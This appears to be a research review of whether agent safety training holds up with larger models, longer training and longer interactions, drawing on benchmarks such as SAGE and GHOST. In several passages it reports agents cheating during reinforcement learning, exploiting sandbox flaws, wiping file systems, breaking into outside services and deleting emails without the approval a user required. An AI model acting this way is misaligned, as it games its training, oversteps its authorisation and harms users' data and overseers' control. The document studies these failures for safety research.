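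### A larger model

The academic studies give mixed evidence on whether safety training works better or worse as models grow. In Loye and colleagues' experiments, the advantage of rubrics over rules shrank from 8.3 points of average risk on Qwen3-8B to 1.6 on Qwen3-14B. Zhan and colleagues' training of search agents helped the larger model more, lowering the rate of harmful answers on WildTeaming by 40 points for the 3-billion-parameter model and by 68 for the 7-billion-parameter one. In Lan and colleagues' privacy experiments, the share of messages without restricted details rose by 22 to 28 points in all four Qwen2.5 models, which ranged from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The step from 14 billion parameters to 552 billion is much larger than any the studies cover.

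Size alone doesn't make an agent safe. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models as agents in 1,072 simulated work scenarios. A language model plays a user who presses the agent to do something it shouldn't, such as closing a building permit while a fire inspection is pending, and a judge model decides whether the agent behaved unsafely. On average, 47.1% of attempts were unsafe. The rate was below 10% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but above 80% for Llama-3.3-70B, which is larger than any model in the academic training studies. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, had a rate of around 50%.

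The safer agents in this test also tended to get more done. Across the twelve models, the rank correlation between the unsafe rate and the share of tasks at least partly completed was −0.85. But the models differ in age, developer and training data as well as size, so the correlation can't show how enlarging a model would change the effect of a safety term.

A more capable model can also misbehave in ways that a small one can't. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that agents frequently tried to cheat during reinforcement learning or accidentally crashed their environments. Some exploited recently disclosed flaws in the file-system and security software of their sandboxes, and some obtained answers through servers that supply software packages. Agents also deleted critical programs, damaged system files and removed the whole file system, which seems more serious than the harm in the file-deletion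 task.

An 8-billion-parameter model is unlikely to find and exploit a flaw in an operating system, so a safety term in its reward would have few or no such attempts to penalise during training. Tests on small agents alone therefore don't show whether the term would discourage this behaviour in larger ones. It might do so indirectly, if the agent learned a general reluctance to exceed its authority.

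DeepSeek relies largely on containment, restricting what each sandbox can access on the machine and over the network. It also counts a crashed environment as a failed attempt and sends what it calls a "repercussion" signal to the training system. If that signal lowers the reward, it is a narrow safety term that covers damage a program can easily detect. An agent that wipes a user's folder without crashing anything would not trigger the signal.

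In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, another case of agents going beyond what their developer had authorised. These incidents show that large-scale training hasn't solved the problem. They didn't test rubrics, pairwise judges or trained attackers, so they can't be used to judge whether those methods would have prevented it.

Larger models create a further difficulty when they start out safer, because fewer groups of attempts contain unsafe behaviour to penalise. A large developer could collect many examples of a rare lapse by sampling more, though most attempts would still provide no safety signal. If one attempt in 1,000 is unsafe, 56,000 attempts would contain about 56 unsafe ones, while ten million would contain about 10,000.

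### More training updates

In the coding and computer-use experiments, how long a safety gain lasted seemed to depend on what the later reward encouraged. But those runs were short, and even the longest HackTrace runs stopped at step 360.

DeepSeek's training continues well beyond a single run, and performance keeps rising with more steps. Between runs, DeepSeek merges checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from different scaffolds or configurations and starts the next run from the result. If only one of those checkpoints was trained with a safety term, merging could dilute the safety behavior it learned. The distillation stage that follows could also weaken or strengthen that behavior, depending on how safely the teacher model behaves. The academic experiments don't test merging or distillation.

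### What longer agent training teaches

A reward for finishing tasks may affect an agent's individual actions differently from its overall success. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied this with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Their tasks measure capability, not safety: a grid-navigation game (FrozenLake), multi-turn coding (DeepCoder-MT), function calling (the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard), and database queries (InterCode-SQL).

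To test single actions, the original and the trained model each chose the next action 16 times at positions taken from the middle of attempts. FrozenLake moves were scored by their exact value, which could be calculated, and DeepCoder-MT code by the share of tests it passed. The trained Qwen3-4B chose better actions than the original in only 42.8% of the FrozenLake positions and 46.8% of the coding ones, and its average action was no better.

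The trained model was much better than the original at recovering from a wrong action. When Zhu and colleagues inserted one just before the comparison, the trained model chose better in 65.7% of the FrozenLake positions and 67.3% of the coding ones. From such positions, it completed 51.3% of the FrozenLake attempts, compared with 38.6% for the original model, and 38.5% of the coding attempts, compared with 22.9%.

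The split also widened during training. On DeepCoder-MT, the reward for whole attempts rose by 0.331 while the average score of single steps fell by 0.097. Part of this decline may be harmless, because an agent can learn something useful by submitting incomplete code and reading the error, even though that step scores badly on the tests. That explanation doesn't work for FrozenLake, where the value of a move already accounts for everything the agent could do afterwards.

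This matters for safety because some mistakes can't be undone. An agent that has learned to try something, look at the result and correct itself will do well at coding, but in the file-deletion task the same habit could lead it to delete files before checking them. Zhu and colleagues raise this concern about financial and database operations, but they did not measure harm, and an agent that is casual about draft code might still be careful with deletions.

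Their results also depend on how many turns the agent has. The table shows the percentage of tasks that Qwen3-4B solved in at least one of eight attempts. BudgetMix, their variant of the training, gives each group of attempts a random turn limit between a tenth of the maximum and the maximum, and tells the agent how many turns remain.

| Task | Quarter of the turns: untrained / GRPO / GRPO with BudgetMix | All turns: untrained / GRPO / GRPO with BudgetMix |
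|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 30.3 / 28.7 / 37.6 | 61.6 / 72.4 / 73.5 |
| DeepCoder-MT | 34.0 / 29.2 / 38.1 | 48.3 / 59.0 / 61.2 |
| Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard | 3.0 / 2.5 / 8.5 | 26.4 / 30.2 / 30.8 |
| InterCode-SQL | 23.1 / 23.1 / 28.9 | 33.5 / 46.0 / 47.5 |

Ordinary GRPO clearly helps on every task when the agent has all its turns, but gives no advantage on any task with a quarter of them. BudgetMix does better in both cases, and on DeepCoder-MT it also prevented the decline in single-step scores. With fewer turns for retries, the agent has more reason to get each action right. An experiment with a safety term could show whether having fewer turns also makes an agent more careful about irreversible actions, or whether it makes the agent skip a check to save a turn.

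Scoring each step separately is the more obvious remedy. In FrozenLake, rewards based on the exact value of each move made the agent's performance much steadier across turn limits. On the Berkeley benchmark, where no exact values exist, two methods that give finer feedback than GRPO did no better when turns were short. This suggests a safety score for every action would help only if it were accurate. AgentDoG 1.5, which judges whole trajectories, misses about a fifth of the unsafe ones, and single actions may be harder to judge.

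DeepSeekMath's experiments suggested that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing behaviour more frequent. For agents that act over many turns, however, Zhu and colleagues found that the trained model solved tasks that the original had not solved in the same number of attempts. Most of the trained model's individual actions were still plausible for the original, but the original was very unlikely to produce the whole successful sequence. This is encouraging for safety training, because a long, careful procedure may be learnable even if the untrained agent almost never completes it. By the same reasoning, an agent could learn a long harmful sequence of ordinary-looking steps.

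### Pressure to write less

Frontier training also rewards things that can compete with caution, such as brevity. DeepSeek lets users choose how much effort the model puts into reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 100, and trains this with a penalty:

penalty = k × reasoning tokens / reference length, up to a fixed maximum

The factor k shrinks exponentially as the requested effort rises. The public service offers efforts of 50, 75 and 100. As a made-up example, if k fell by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) for every 25 points, the penalty per reasoning token would be about seven times as large at 50 as at 100.

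A safety check uses reasoning tokens. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, which also penalised length, Qwen3-4B-Thinking almost stopped writing safety checks, though it still became more resistant to direct injection. The DeepSeek training compares attempts only with others at the same effort level, so the model could learn to check its actions at high effort and skip the checks at low effort. A developer who adds a safety term to this kind of training would need to test the agent at every effort level.

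### Longer interactions with a pushy user

Jia and colleagues tested directly whether agents become less safe when interactions last longer. They ran 180 of their scenarios twice on five models, once with at most four turns and once with at most ten. A turn here is one user message and the agent's response. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Type of risk | Scenarios | Unsafe, at most 4 turns | Unsafe, at most 10 turns |
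|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon instability | 35 | 62.9% (22) | 80.0% (28) |
| Objective drift | 35 | 62.9% (22) | 62.9% (22) |
| All 14 other types | 110 | 30.9% (34) | 35.5% (39) |
| Total | 180 | 43.3% (78) | 49.4% (89) |

Long-horizon instability, in which errors accumulate over many steps, got worse with length. Objective drift, in which the agent gradually moves away from its original task, did not get worse, although one would expect it to.

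The rise from 62.9% to 80.0% is a net change of six scenarios. The paired test that Jia and colleagues use would give a p-value of about 0.03 at best, and only if no scenario changed in the other direction. The simulated user also writes new messages in each run, so some outcomes would change by chance. The result makes it plausible that a four-turn test misses some failures, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many.

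It also does not separate the effect of length from the effect of pressure, because each extra turn brings another message from a user trying to make the agent misbehave. An agent that spends ten turns reading files without that pressure might show no increase.

Jia and colleagues examined 170 unsafe attempts in detail and found that the first unsafe act came in the first two turns in 93 of them (54.7%), so short academic tests can catch failures like these. But if the attempts came from the main experiment, which allowed at most four turns, the figure can't show how common failures are after the fourth turn.

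### Forgetting a rule without any attack

An agent can also break a rule simply because the user stated it long ago. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to clean up an inbox and to get approval before deleting any email. The agent complies. After many unrelated exchanges, the user asks it to continue cleaning, and it deletes emails without approval.

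They built 103 scenarios like this, covering files, email, finance and other tools. Each has a short-history and a long-history version, and in each case the user either repeats the rule when the task resumes or doesn't. Nobody attacks the agent or tries to mislead it. Programs check both the actions and the final state, so an agent that breaks the rule and then repairs the damage still counts as unsafe.

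A "GHOST" event is a matched pair in which the agent completes the task safely when the user repeats the rule and unsafely when the rule appears only in the long history. The table gives percentages for long histories, averaged over five runs. The last column divides the GHOST rate by the share of tasks that the agent completed safely with the rule repeated, which shows how often an agent that can follow the rule stops following it when the user doesn't repeat it.

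| Model | Unsafe completion, rule repeated | Unsafe completion, rule only in history | GHOST rate | GHOST events per 100 safe completions with the rule repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0 | 12.4 | 11.5 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.2 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.2 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 11 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.9 | 9.7 | 6.8 | 9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.5 | 31.1 | 27.8 | 34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5 | 25.0 | 8.5 | 65 |

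The length of the history causes most of the unsafe completions. With a short history, GPT-5.5 completed only 1.0% of tasks unsafely, even when the user didn't repeat the rule. Its GHOST rate with the long history is rather uncertain, with a 95% interval of 6.4% to 17.1%, but the difference is large.

The large models break the rule much less often than the two small ones. Llama-3.1-8B's GHOST rate looks low only because it completes few tasks safely. Size therefore seems to help, but GPT-5.5 still breaks the rule in about one in eight cases where it could follow it.

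These long histories contain only about 6,000 tokens, spread over 56 to 160 turns, which is less than 1% of the million tokens that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash can handle. An agent therefore doesn't need to work for days before this problem appears, and researchers with modest hardware could train against it. They could put a ready-made history in the prompt, with a rule near the beginning, and let the agent act for only a few turns. The AgentDoG 1.5 and AdvSim2Real experiments trained Qwen3.5-4B, the model that forgot the rule so often, but nobody seems to have tested whether their training made it forget more or less often.

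The small model Qwen3.5-4B can mostly follow a rule when reminded of it. Shen and colleagues built a system that stores each rule with a description of when it applies and adds it to the prompt when a matching task comes up. This alone cut the model's unsafe completions from 31.1% to 4.3% and raised its safe completions from 47.0% to 76.3%. A general reminder to follow earlier rules barely helped (28.0% unsafe). Adding a second stage that checks each action before it runs cut unsafe completions to 1.9% and raised safe ones to 81.2%. Real conversations may be harder, because every scenario in the group's own benchmark has a clear rule to find.

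Longer trajectories also make a safety penalty less precise, because basic GRPO applies it to the whole attempt. When one action is harmful, the penalty also discourages the other three in a four-action attempt, or the other 999 in a 1,000-action attempt. The agent should still learn to avoid the harmful action, because that action appears mainly in penalised attempts, but it will need more attempts to do so.

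### How small risks add up

Suppose that an agent has a 0.1% chance of doing harm with each risky action. If the actions are independent, then:

chance of any harm in n actions = 1 − (1 − risk per action)ⁿ

| Risk per action | 4 actions | 20 actions | 100 actions | 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

An agent with an independent 0.1% risk of doing harm on each action looks almost perfectly safe over four actions, but has a 63% chance of doing harm at least once over 1,000. Safety training that cuts the risk per action tenfold lowers that chance to 9.5%, but it rises to 63% again over 10,000 actions.

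Real actions are usually not independent, so the true figure could be much lower or higher. An agent might misread the user's rule at the start of one attempt in 1,000 and then break it with every action in that attempt. Its average risk per action is then 0.1%, and only 0.1% of its attempts are harmful, however long they last. An agent that does harm exactly once in every 1,000 actions has the same average risk, but every attempt of 1,000 actions is harmful. The average rate per action therefore isn't enough to work out the risk of a long attempt, and researchers have to run long attempts or measure how the risk changes as an attempt goes on.

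Shen and colleagues prove a version of the formula that doesn't require independence. It assumes that, after any history without a violation, the next risky action has at least a fixed chance ε of being harmful. Each risky action therefore multiplies the chance of remaining safe by at most 1 − ε, so the chance of harm within n risky actions is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the agent keeps meeting risky situations forever, it will almost certainly do harm.

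The conclusion depends on that assumption. The agent that misreads a rule once in 1,000 attempts doesn't satisfy it, because an attempt that begins well stays safe. The minimum risk could also shrink over time. If it were 0.1% for the first action, a quarter of that for the second, a ninth for the third and so on, the total guaranteed risk would never exceed about 0.16%. The GHOST experiments don't show which case is realistic, because each run tests one resumed task rather than a long series. They do show that the risk can rise with the length of the history, which the simple formula doesn't account for.

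The formula also shows how hard it is to confirm that an agent is safe enough for long work. To keep the chance of harm at 1% over 1,000 independent risky actions, the risk per action has to be about 1 in 100,000. If an agent passed all of the roughly 2,000 cases in Agent-SafetyBench, and each counted as one independent risky action, the result would only rule out risks above about 0.15% per action, with 95% confidence. A risk of 0.15% per action still gives a 78% chance of harm over 1,000 actions.

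Showing that the risk is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 risky actions with no violations. Some academic groups could run that many attempts, since AgentSafeEvo's training sampled about 307,000 trajectories. Writing enough different test cases would be harder, because repeating the same 2,000 cases 150 times would mostly measure how the agent handles those 2,000.
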